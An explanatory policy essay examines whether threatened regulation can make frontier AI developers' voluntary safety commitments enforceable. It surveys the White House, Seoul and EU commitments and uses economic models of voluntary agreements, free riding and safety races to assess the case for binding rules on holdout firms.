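# Can the threat of regulation make AI companies' voluntary commitments enforceable? The case for regulating the holdouts

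## What have AI companies promised, and what does "enforceable" mean?

In AI policy, a voluntary commitment is a public promise about safety that no law required a company to make. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made such promises since 2023 at the White House, at international summits and in policies on their own websites. Most concern testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft, and withholding those that prove too risky to release. A developer that breaks a promise usually faces no fine or court case, and it can withdraw or reword the promise.

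AI companies keep making new commitments. In November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed French President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, which promises shutdown mechanisms. The French group CeSIA objected that the document lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Weeks later, several of the same firms signed the ten "Dumfries House Principles" (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

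CeSIA's objection applies to nearly all of these promises, and there are two responses to it. One is that a government can make the promises enforceable by making clear that it will legislate if companies break them. Companies will then keep their word because they expect a law they did not write to be worse for them.

The other argument is about holdouts, which are firms that refuse a commitment most of their rivals have made, or make it and do not act on it. Leaders are firms whose voluntary safety practice is ahead of most of the industry. Once the leaders regulate themselves, binding rules for the holdouts should be easier to pass, because the leaders have shown that the practice works and have little to lose from a law that requires it.

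### What the companies promised

Seven companies signed the White House commitments of 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the fact sheet in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight promises. The one that matters most here is red-teaming, which means having people inside and outside the firm attack a model to find out what harm it can do. The companies also promised to:

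- share information about risks with each other and with governments
- guard their unreleased model weights (the numbers a trained model consists of; anyone who steals them can run the model)
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- label AI-generated audio and images
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do
- do research on social harms such as bias
- build systems that help with problems like cancer and climate change

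Eight more companies joined in September 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) names them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability.

The wording is looser than the list suggests. Promises that mention particular models cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which then included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A signatory could therefore release a model about as strong as GPT-4 without testing it and still keep its promises. For the September group, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the threshold to the most advanced model the company itself had produced. That was probably a sensible fix, since the original wording would have covered almost no models from a firm well behind the frontier.

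Ee and O'Brien also pointed out, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, that the companies never said how red-teaming results would affect decisions to release a model. The companies had agreed to release weights "only when intended", which doesn't settle when a company should release them. The signatories disagreed about this. Meta let anyone download some of its most advanced models, while most of the others held theirs back. Some of the promises involved outside oversight, but PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) reported that nobody had specified who would audit the companies or hold them to account. The companies intended the commitments to last only until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

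The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 added a promise to say in advance what would make a company stop. The British and South Korean governments announced them with sixteen signatories. All seven of the original White House companies signed, as did Cohere, IBM and xAI. The rest came from outside North America: Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that further organisations joined by February 2025, and a comparison with METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that these were 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia.

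Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, to assess a model's risks before deploying it, and to set thresholds beyond which those risks would be intolerable. "In the extreme", if it could not bring the risks back under the thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. That is a strong promise, but AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lets each company set its own thresholds, consult its home government "as appropriate", and let its approach "evolve" if it explains the change publicly.

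A safety framework, then, is a developer's published policy saying which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The idea is a little older than Seoul. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and was then called ARC Evals, set it out in September 2023 in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, and Anthropic still calls its own framework a Responsible Scaling Policy. METR wanted five things in such a policy:

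- **Limits:** the test results that would show it is unsafe to go on making models more capable.
- **Protections:** the safeguards the company has now, and what they can handle.
- **Evaluation:** how it will catch early signs that a model is nearing a limit.
- **Response:** whether it will pause if its protections fall behind.
- **Accountability:** how outsiders can check that it did what it wrote down.

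Anthropic, for example, requires stronger safeguards for a model that can significantly help people with only a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. By December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework. The updated version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) found capability thresholds in nine of these frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight.

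A company can also revise its own framework, which lets it change the promise that binds it. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4 in 2026. Some revision is healthy in a field where the tests are new, and a higher version number doesn't show whether the promise got weaker.

METR already addressed the holdout problem in its original proposal, which considered what should happen if cautious companies slow down while incautious ones rush ahead. Under the proposal, a developer might in some scenarios continue its own work if it judged its rivals' progress unacceptably dangerous and had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to admit openly that its work was no longer safe. METR also wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

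The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, differs from the other commitments because it is tied to a statute, the AI Act, which already places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. Signing the code is voluntary, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) presents it as a way for providers to show that they meet those duties. The code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all such providers, but the chapter on safety and security applies only to the few with the most advanced models.

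The safety chapter is much more specific than any commitment made in Washington or Seoul. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a signatory must finish a full assessment of a model's risks before putting it on the market, report on the assessment to the AI Office (the Commission's supervisor for these models), and release the model only if the risks are acceptable. The word "acceptable" is vague. Signatories write and justify their own criteria for it, though these must include measurable tiers of risk and a margin of safety.

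The Commission lists 21 companies as full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as quoted in Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025).

Meta signed voluntary commitments in 2023, at Seoul, and again in September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists it among six companies in that last agreement, a new accord with the Trump administration. Meta turned down the text that was tied to a law. Companies seem more willing to sign when signing has fewer consequences, though Kaplan's stated reasons may be the real ones, and one firm's choices don't prove a pattern.

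### Three ways to make a promise stick

AI companies have promised to test their models before release, which the White House fact sheet of July 2023 described as "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release". When people say that government pressure can make a promise like this enforceable, they may mean any of three things, and they often offer evidence for one as evidence for another.

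A threat can get a firm to make the promise, and this kind of pressure has achieved its purpose once the firm signs. The same fact sheet announced that the administration was developing an executive order and would pursue legislation. Nobody explicitly threatened the seven companies, and the public documents don't show why they signed. Still, a company that expects rules has reasons to sign before they arrive. Signing is easy, earns goodwill, and gives the company some say in what "testing" will come to mean.

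Getting a firm to keep its promise is harder than getting it to sign. Suppose that eighteen months after signing, a company has a model ready to ship, a rival about to launch, and a month of outside testing still to do. The threat that got it to sign no longer helps. Whether it finishes the testing now depends on whether it expects somebody to notice if it doesn't, and a government to respond. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, thinks that promises do carry an implicit threat, since breaking them can bring public outrage and government action. He adds that this works only while governments and the public pay attention, and that a company can otherwise abandon its promise with few immediate consequences. A firm that skips testing while its rivals complete theirs may also gain on them, which gives each firm a reason to break its promise even if all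 would be better off testing.

A law can also turn a promise into a duty. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. If such a developer's framework says that it tests every frontier model before release, and it then releases one untested, it has broken the law, whether or not legislators are threatening new regulation. The duty to write a framework also applies to large frontier developers that never made a voluntary commitment.

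Only a law makes a promise legally enforceable. The claim that a *threat* of regulation can make promises enforceable means that the hurried company with a month of testing left will keep its promise because it fears a future law, as it would to avoid a penalty under an existing one. A long list of signatories isn't evidence for this claim, because it shows only that companies were willing to promise.

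The California law also brings up an ambiguity in the phrase "state regulation", which can mean regulation by government in general or by one of the fifty US states. METR's 2023 proposal uses "state" in both senses within a few paragraphs. It refers to "state and national regulation" and also to "states or other authorities" that a developer should work with to limit everyone's scaling. Both arguments apply at either level, because Brussels, Congress or the legislature in Sacramento can threaten regulation or impose a binding rule on holdouts. It is clearer to say "government" for public authority in general and "US state" for one of the fifty.

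### What enforcement requires

Enforcing a promise requires four things: a duty clear enough that a company can breach it, a way to detect the breach, a penalty, and somebody with the power to impose the penalty. This list overlaps with a standard account of accountability by the political scientist Mark Bovens, which Rost (2026) applies to AI in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. Bovens's account requires that outsiders can observe the conduct, and that a competent body can demand a justification for it and impose consequences. A clear duty has to come first, because nobody can judge a company's conduct without a standard. Rost compares six ways of governing AI and treats frontier developers' voluntary commitments as the weakest design of the six.

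The testing promise of 2023 does badly on all four counts. It set no minimum amount of testing, so a company could hire a few outsiders for a short exercise and claim to have kept its word. The main evidence that it had would be the company's own reports. The text contains no penalty and gives nobody the job of imposing one.

The Seoul commitments are a little clearer because, under their text, it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. But a company need only explain "how, if at all," outsiders help check whether it follows its framework, so it may answer "not at all."

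In the EU all four pieces now exist. The duty is more definite. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* quotes a requirement that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test models in addition to the company's own staff. The AI Office receives a report before release and can ask for more. It gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to 3% of global turnover. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts these fines with the White House accord of September 2026, which has no legal force. The penalties are for breaching the AI Act, not the code, but regulators presume that a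 company adhering to the code complies with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this presumption a strong incentive to sign.

A threatened law can provide some of what enforcement requires. The law itself serves as the penalty, and the legislature is the body that imposes it. But the threat doesn't make a vague promise precise or give anyone access to a company's test records. If legislators can't tell whether the hurried company did its last month of testing, they don't know when to carry out the threat, and the company is aware of this.

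## How can a threat of regulation change what a company does?

A threatened law is a cost that a company may or may not have to pay, and the company can change the odds. Take the developer with a month of outside testing left to do. Call the cost of finishing the testing V, and the cost to the company of the threatened law R. The chance of that law is p0 if the company skips the testing and p1 if it does the work. Skipping has an expected cost of p0 × R. Testing costs V for certain, plus p1 × R, since the law might pass anyway. The company does better by testing if

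V < (p0 − p1) × R

Suppose a law would cost a company $200 million, and testing would cut the chance of it passing from 0.4 to 0.1. The company will spend up to 0.3 × $200 million, or $60 million, on testing. Now suppose legislators lose interest, so that the chance is 0.1 without testing and 0.05 with it. The most the company will spend falls by five-sixths, to $10 million, even though the law would cost it just as much as before.

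The incentive depends on how much the company's conduct changes the chance of a law, and that change can be small even when a law is likely. If legislators are set on a law and testing would only lower its chance from 0.95 to 0.9, the incentive is again $10 million. The company may still start testing early, because some of the work will count towards complying with the law. The inequality leaves this out and treats V as money lost if the law passes. It also leaves out the rewards for safety that come from customers, staff and investors, so V is best read as the cost of only those measures the company would not have taken for them anyway.

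### Why acting lowers the chance of a law

*Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) offers an explanation of why p1 should be lower than p0. In its model, a polluting firm first chooses how much to clean up, and a regulator then decides how hard to push for a law. Pushing takes staff time, evidence and political capital. The regulator has less to gain from it if the firm already does much of what the law would require, so it pushes less hard and the law becomes less likely.

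Self-regulation that makes a law less likely is called forestalling. It can be bad for the public even when the firm does clean up. Fleckinger and Glachant found that self-regulation improves welfare if the regulator's only alternative is a law, but reduces it if the regulator would otherwise have negotiated an agreement with the firm. By making a small improvement early, the firm weakens the threat that the regulator could have used to negotiate a better agreement.

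Campaigners can lose interest in the same way. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models consumers who find it costly to organise politically, and firms that discourage them from organising by showing some restraint.

It seems obvious that a likelier law should produce more voluntary action, but Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, showed that it need not. In their model no bill appears unless a campaign group pays for a political fight, and industry can keep the group at home by doing enough voluntarily. Suppose the fight would cost the group a tenth of what it would gain from the law. Their formulas then give the following:

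| Chance that a bill would pass | Share of the law's requirements needed to keep campaigners at home | What industry does |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | about a third | acts |
| 50% | four-fifths | does nothing and takes its chances |
| 90% | about nine-tenths | acts |

When a law has a 15% chance of passing, industry can remove the risk cheaply. At 50%, removing it would require the last steps of a clean-up, which are the most expensive, and the law may well fail anyway. At 90%, industry expects to pay for most of those steps whatever it does. Lyon and Maxwell thought this could explain why some American companies were cutting greenhouse gas emissions in the early 2000s, while the Bush administration flatly rejected mandatory limits. It also means that voluntary action is a poor guide to how strong a threat is.

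### Bargaining with a law in the background

Governments often negotiate with companies. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) models this as a bargain between a regulator and a polluting firm, where legislation may follow if the talks fail. The firm compares the cost of an agreement with the cost of the law multiplied by the probability that it passes. The regulator also compares the agreement with the uncertain prospect of legislation. They can settle on any agreement that both prefer to that prospect, and their relative bargaining power determines which one they reach.

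In an invented AI example, a law would require 100 days of outside testing for a developer's next model, at $2 million a day. The law has a 0.4 chance of passing if the developer and the regulator can't agree on voluntary testing, so the developer's expected cost without a deal is $80 million. Economists often assume that firms can do the same work more cheaply when they choose their own methods, so voluntary testing in this example costs $1.6 million a day. The developer will agree to anything up to 50 days. A regulator who cares only about days of testing, and values each day equally, will accept no fewer than 40, because a 0.4 chance of 100 days is worth 40 days. They will settle somewhere between 40 and 50.

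The earlier working paper *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) found that with a single firm, some mutually beneficial agreement always exists. The agreement is generally stricter when the law is more likely to pass. In the testing example, raising the chance of the law to 0.8 moves the range to between 80 and 100 days. If the chance is high enough, the agreement can reach the level that is best for society, but this is not guaranteed.

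An agreement is therefore only about as strong as the threat behind it. With a 0.4 chance of legislation, the regulator gets at most half of what the law would have required, but gets it for certain. *Voluntary vs. Mandatory Approaches to Nonpoint Pollution Control* (Segerson, 1998) summarises the 1998 model as showing that an agreement may protect the environment either more or less than mandatory rules would have, depending on how likely regulation is, who bargains better and, where the regulator also offers a subsidy, the cost of raising the money.

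### What makes a threat believable

Companies have to guess p0. *Legislative Threats* (Halfteck, 2006) separates the credibility of a threat, meaning whether legislators intend to carry it out, from whether the chance of enactment is high enough to matter. A committee chair may be determined to introduce a bill that lacks majority support, while a governing party may have a majority but not want to use it to regulate AI. If legislators have a 0.8 chance of trying to regulate and a 0.5 chance of succeeding if they try, p0 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so halving either chance would halve p0.

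Halfteck, a legal scholar who drew on ten case studies, writes that legislators' threats can be believable because they have committed themselves in advance, have a reputation for following through, or are emotionally invested. Emotion can help because an angry legislator may press on with a bill that a calmer one would drop as not worth the trouble.

Every threat of this kind also includes a promise that legislators will hold off if companies comply. If companies don't believe that promise, they will still expect regulation after complying (a high p1), so they gain nothing by acting. The promise is hard to keep in AI because one legislature can't commit another to holding off. A developer that satisfies Congress may still face a law in California or the European Union.

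Segerson notes that a threat isn't credible unless the regulator is prepared to carry it out, and American agencies often can't. Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2004), in *The Use of Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policymaking in the U.S*, explain that Congress keeps regulatory agencies at arm's length from policymaking, so they lack the credibility to threaten new regulation. European agreements more often have a credible threat behind them. The White House had a similar problem in July 2023 when it told the seven AI companies that it would pursue legislation, because it could issue an executive order by itself but needed Congress to pass a law.

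Officials can make a threat of regulation more convincing without legislating. Álvarez Ugarte (2026), in *Ruling by bullying*, includes hearings, consultation papers and formal requests for information among the steps that usually come before regulation. He argues that when officials take such steps, companies can reasonably infer that the officials are more committed, and the threat has more effect.

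But officials needn't threaten anybody for companies to feel pressure. Political scientists call the background possibility of state intervention the "shadow of hierarchy", a phrase that Adrienne Héritier and Dirk Lehmkuhl examined in a 2008 article. Companies govern themselves under this shadow when they know that a government could impose binding rules if it disliked the result. Álvarez Ugarte gives an example from American broadcasting in the 1970s. The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission suggested that networks set aside family viewing hours, and described this as sharing some thoughts. The networks quickly did as he wished. (Whether officials may lawfully press companies like this is a separate question.)

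The effect of a threat depends on what the government can actually do. If companies can see that a legislature is deadlocked, its threats won't worry them much. A regulator that already has real powers is in a very different position from a legislature that is only considering a law. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's 1992 book *Responsive Regulation* describes how such a regulator can combine persuasion and threats in an enforcement pyramid. The regulator starts with persuasion at the wide base, and most cases should end there. If a firm doesn't cooperate, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then to civil penalties, then to criminal ones, and finally, at the narrow top, to suspending or revoking the firm's licence. When the firm starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

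Ayres and Braithwaite thought persuasion would work best when severe penalties were visibly available and rarely necessary. They also drew a pyramid for whole industries, with self-regulation at the base, government-enforced self-regulation above it, and direct rules with penalties higher still. On this view, a regulator that threatens a firm is signaling its willingness to move up the pyramid. The EU's AI Office can already escalate to some extent, since it can ask a developer for information and later fine it. Congress can escalate only by passing a law, after which it can no longer use the prospect of that law as a threat.

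### Signing, then keeping the promise

The inequality applies once when a company signs a commitment and again when it has to keep it. Suppose legislators relax as soon as a company signs, so that the chance of a law drops from 0.4 to 0.1. The company has then gained $60 million in expected value just by announcing the commitment. It still has a reason to do the testing only if the effect of testing on the chance of a law is worth more to the company than the testing costs.

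Suppose the month of testing costs $30 million, including the delay to the release. If legislators were certain to find out that the company had skipped the tests, and the chance of a law then went back to 0.4, skipping them would cost $60 million, so the company would do them. But if legislators had only a one in five chance of finding out, the expected cost of skipping the tests would be $12 million, and the company would release the model without them.

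Delay also weakens the threat. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, modelled agreements that no court will enforce. If a firm breaks the agreement, the regulator can only ask the legislature for the law that the agreement was supposed to replace, and that law comes later. The firm therefore complies only if complying costs no more than the future law would, discounted for the delay. Glachant points out that a firm may also sign with no intention of complying, just to postpone legislation.

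AI developers could discount future costs steeply. A developer that is sure it will be caught, but treats a dollar of cost two years from now as 40 cents today, values the $60 million at $24 million and skips the $30 million of testing. An electricity company would be unlikely to reason like this, but an AI developer might if it believes its next release will decide who leads the market.

Companies can also lobby to make a law less likely, without doing anything for safety. If $10 million of lobbying would cut the chance of a law from 0.4 to 0.1, it is a better buy than $30 million of testing. After that, testing could save the company at most another $20 million, so it no longer has a reason to test. In Glachant's model, lobbying weakens the law rather than stopping it, which also gives companies less reason to keep an agreement. He found that an agreement never achieves the best outcome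 for society, though it sometimes does better than the law that a lobbied legislature would pass.

### Six firms and one threat

Legislators rarely threaten a single company. Suppose they threaten six frontier developers with a law that would again cost each of them $200 million. Testing costs each firm $30 million. The chance that the law passes is 0.4 if none of the six does its testing, and each firm that does lowers the chance by 0.05, so it falls to 0.1 if all six do.

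| Expected cost to one firm | The other five test | The other five don't |
|---|---|---|
| It tests | $50 million | $100 million |
| It doesn't | $30 million | $80 million |

Each of the six firms is $30 million better off if they all test than if none do. But whatever the others do, each firm comes out $20 million ahead by not testing. Its own testing reduces its expected cost by only 0.05 × $200 million, or $10 million, while its rivals get the other $50 million of benefit. All six therefore have a reason to free ride, which means taking the benefit of others' testing without sharing the cost. The same threat would have led a single firm to spend up to $60 million, but it leads none of the six to test. Segerson and Miceli had also noted that free riding can make an agreement less likely when there are several firms.

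Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, reached a more hopeful result with a different kind of threat. In their model, a regulator sets a ceiling on an industry's total emissions and taxes every firm if the industry exceeds it. In their simplest example, two identical firms each emit 10 units and make a profit of $100. If their total emissions exceed the ceiling of 16 units, a tax of $4 a unit leads each firm to cut its emissions to 8, and each keeps $64 after tax.

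If the firms share the cuts voluntarily, each emits 8 and keeps $96. If one refuses and still emits 10, the other must cut to 6 to meet the ceiling. The firm that refuses then keeps $100, and the other keeps $84.

Full cooperation doesn't last, because either firm can gain $4 by dropping out. But the remaining firm still does all the work, since $84 is better than $64. Dawson and Segerson show that this also holds in larger industries. The only stable group that meets the target is the smallest one whose members do at least as well as they would under the tax. No member leaves, because one more departure would trigger the tax for everyone.

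In this model, holdouts are normal even when the threat works, and they earn more than the firms that comply. If no single firm would gain by meeting the target alone, inaction by every firm is also a stable outcome. The voluntary route wastes money because one firm makes expensive cuts while its rival could have made cheap ones. Together, the two firms earn $184 before tax, compared with $192 if the regulator had imposed the tax.

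The six developers behave differently because none of them is ever decisive. Legislators could change that by naming a threshold. Suppose they made it clear that the chance of a law would stay at 0.4 unless at least four firms finished their testing, in which case it would fall to 0.1. If three firms have finished, a fourth can save an expected $60 million by spending $30 million on testing. Four firms would test and two would not. This works only if legislators can count the firms that really tested, as Dawson and Segerson's regulator can measure emissions. The promises made at the White House and Seoul gave them no reliable way to do so.

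The effect of a threat also depends on what the threatened law would do. The tax in the two-firm example hurts because each firm pays it on top of the cost of cutting emissions. If the regulator had threatened only to cap each firm's emissions at 8, both firms would have kept $96 under the cap. A firm making $84 because it was also making its rival's share of the cuts would then prefer the law to the voluntary arrangement. Dawson and Segerson found that under such a threat the voluntary approach survives only if every firm takes part.

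Joint negotiations are also difficult because the firms have to agree on the text. *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Manzini 2000) found a "toughest firm principle", meaning that the firm with the most aggressive attitude towards environmental control largely determines the outcome. If AI companies bargain in the same way, the most reluctant signatory sets the level of commitment for everyone. That might partly explain why the 2023 commitments were so loose, although nobody has published a record of those talks that would settle the question.

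### A race in which pledges have penalties

Most of these models come from environmental policy, where a firm that cuts its emissions loses money but doesn't usually lose its market. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models AI development as a race in which precautions slow a team down. Two teams compete for a large prize over an average of 100 rounds of development, and split it if they finish together. In each round, a team that takes precautions pays a small cost, while a team that skips them pays nothing and moves faster, at 1.5 times the speed in the main example. A team that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it had gained.

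With the standard settings and a 50% risk of disaster, two safe teams average 51 points each per round, and two reckless teams average 38.5 each. When a reckless team races a safe one, the reckless team averages about 76 and the safe team less than 1. Both teams would therefore rather both be safe than both be reckless, but each would do much worse as the only safe one.

Han and colleagues then worked out what happens in a population of 100 players who tend to copy whichever strategy is earning more. At a speed of 1.5, when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, recklessness spreads even though the players would be better off if everyone chose safety. Above that range, players choose safety without any pressure. Below it, they do better if everybody takes the risk, so a regulator that punishes all unsafe work makes them worse off, which is the over-regulation in the paper's title.

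That conclusion depends on leaving out harm to the public. In the paper's model, a disaster makes the reckless team lose its winnings and harms nobody outside the race, so a 30% chance of disaster can be a risk worth taking. Yet harm to the public is most of what regulators worry about with an AI system that could help somebody build a biological weapon. If the public bears the damage, the case against punishing all unsafe work is much weaker than the paper suggests.

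Before the race, the two teams can pledge to each other to take safety precautions, and the pledge takes effect only if both make it. A team that breaks the pledge loses speed. In one version of the model, its speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5, which makes it slower than a safe rival. Either the rival imposes this penalty, losing some speed itself, or an outside institution does. A team that never pledged can skip precautions without penalty.

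Under these rules, in much of the range where recklessness had been spreading, players come to make pledges, keep them and punish players who break theirs. When risk is low, they go faster and don't pledge. Pledges work less well when punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, because some players then pledge and race anyway.

Han and colleagues let teams choose whether to pledge, but a pledge is binding once made. They call the sanctioning "essential" and describe their proposal as a kind of voluntary "hard law". Their result therefore does not support relying on unenforced promises, although the paper's title could be read to mean that voluntary commitments can replace regulation. Without the penalty, a team that pledges and then cheats is in the same position as a reckless team racing a safe one. It gets the 76 points, and the team that kept its pledge gets almost nothing.

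In this model, nobody punishes holdouts, but they don't gain either, because teams that are willing to pledge race too when a rival refuses. With a 50% risk, a holdout then averages 38.5 points instead of the 51 it could have had by pledging, so pledging spreads. In its 2023 proposal, METR similarly said that a cautious developer might carry on if its rivals were dangerously incautious. The threat to race can discourage a company from holding out, but if it refuses to pledge anyway, both companies build AI without precautions.

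## What is the argument for regulating the holdouts, and does it hold together?

A developer that faces a holdout in a race can do little except race as well. A government can order the holdout to take precautions, and supporters of the holdout argument think this becomes much easier once the leading developers take those precautions voluntarily. In steps, the argument is:

1. Some developers already follow a safety practice that no law requires, such as testing models for dangerous abilities before release.
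2. Their experience shows legislators that the practice is workable, and gives them a text to start from and people who know how to apply it.
3. A law requiring the practice would cost these leaders little and would remove the advantage that rivals get by skipping it. The leaders therefore won't fight the law and may support it.
4. The firms that still oppose the law are few, and the government has power over them.
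5. Legislators don't conclude from the leaders' good conduct that no law is needed.
6. So a binding rule that covers the holdouts is easier to pass than it would have been if the leaders had done nothing.

Advocates focus on steps 2 and 3, and critics mainly attack step 5. The conclusion is fairly modest because it only compares two chances of passing a law, both of which could be small.

### What the leaders contribute

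Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) is an early statement of the argument. Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the design of safety frameworks, thought that adopting frameworks would make effective regulation "easier rather than harder". He thought they would give regulators information about existing practice, get companies used to the necessary procedures, and make it respectable to say that AI development needs serious precautions. He expected some companies never to adopt a framework, so he didn't think frameworks could replace regulation. He would have had "significant reservations" about them if he thought they made regulation harder. He presented this view as a judgement, saying that he was no expert on policy but that people with more experience seemed broadly to agree with him.

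Most obviously, the leaders show that the practice is feasible. A company that opposes a rule will often say that nobody could comply and stay in business, which is hard to maintain when several rivals already comply. Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* (2024) reported, after the company's first year under its own framework, that companies could follow such a policy and still compete. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 the following year, it named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as rivals with similar approaches.

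But a practice that nobody can check is weak evidence of feasibility. In the same 2024 article, Anthropic conceded that the public and lawmakers had no way to verify whether any AI company was following its framework. A company may have found testing cheap because it did very little of it.

Voluntary testing can also show legislators why they need a law. When the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, urged the governor to sign it, its press release (*WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*) quoted a group of experts the governor had convened. The experts had found growing evidence that AI models could help novices with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they pointed to companies' "own reporting" of jumps in dangerous capabilities. Some of the evidence for a law therefore came from companies that had tested for dangerous capabilities before anyone required them to.

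Whoever drafts a law must decide which tests to require, how often companies should run them, and which safeguards each result should trigger. METR saw frameworks as a testbed for these questions. It hoped that several companies would adopt them, that outsiders would criticise them, and that the companies would work out the details by using them. Regulators could then draw on the practices and hire the people who had run them. Anthropic called its framework a "prototype" for regulation. It suggested that regulators could compare companies' frameworks and hold a company to account if its own fell obviously below the best, which would let the leading companies set the standard for the rest.

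The leaders may also stop opposing a law. Suppose a law requires each of six developers to spend $30 million on testing and $2 million on paperwork. If none of them tests already, the law would cost each of them $32 million, so together they would spend up to $192 million to defeat it. If four of them already test, the law would cost those four only the $2 million each for paperwork. The most that all six would spend then falls to $72 million, $64 million of it from the two holdouts.

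The argument works only if the law requires no more than the leaders already do. METR expected outsiders to want higher standards than developers had set for themselves, and a law with higher standards would cost the leaders money too. Legislators may therefore have to choose between a stronger law and the leaders' support.

Some leaders may want the law because it removes the advantage other firms gain by avoiding the cost of testing. Suppose skipping the tests lets a holdout launch a month early and take $50 million of business from a leader. If a law prevents this and its paperwork costs the leader $2 million, the law is worth $48 million to the leader. Wiener's office used this reasoning when it said that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field".

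Anthropic has made a related point about the leaders themselves. In its endorsement, Anthropic warned that without the law, developers could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety programmes in order to compete. Shortly before the law took effect in January 2026, Anthropic wrote that it ensures that commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". A company that expects to be tempted has a reason to want a law that binds it as well as its rivals. (It may also want the law because its rivals would find compliance harder, which is where the charge of regulatory capture comes in.)

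Some supporters of frameworks argue that if 80% of an industry has accepted a standard and the other 20% has not, the remedy is obvious, and governments are good at applying obvious remedies. That may be true, but it is a claim about how legislatures behave. A legislature might instead decide to work on something else because most of the industry has already accepted the standard.

### When good conduct heads off the law

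Industries have often regulated themselves in the hope of avoiding a law. Maxwell and colleagues quote the technical director of an American appliance manufacturers' association, who thought the only way to avoid government regulation was "to move faster than the government". They also cite six Wall Street securities firms that agreed in 1995 to tighten their controls on derivatives sales to try to head off legal restrictions.

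Their model shows how voluntary clean-up can prevent a law. Consumers in the model find it costly to organise and lobby. Clean-up makes them better off whether or not they organise, but it increases the benefit of not organising by more. If companies clean up enough, consumers don't organise and no law passes.

This needn't leave consumers worse off. In the case that Maxwell and colleagues concentrate on, voluntary clean-up reduces what a lobbied legislature would later require, but by less than the amount cleaned up. For example, ten tonnes of voluntary cuts might reduce the mandatory cuts by six tonnes, so consumers who lobbied for a law would still get four tonnes more in total cuts. If they choose not to lobby even then, they must prefer the result. The holdout argument still fails in this case, because no law is passed.

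Yet all the firms in this model are identical, so it contains no holdouts. If they all clean up by the same amount, campaigners have nobody left to complain about. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) has no holdouts either, because it models a single firm facing a boycott. When a regulator is also present, the firm regulates itself to pre-empt public rules, while the activists keep up the boycott to make those rules more likely.

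Holdouts seem to matter a good deal in practice. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) report experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* Hearing about fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less supportive of much stricter government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. A visible holdout may therefore help sustain demand for a law, and the worst outcome for advocates of regulation could be a weak promise that every company signs. The Seoul commitments, which have many signatories and let companies choose their own thresholds, are closer to that outcome than the EU code, which Meta refused to sign.

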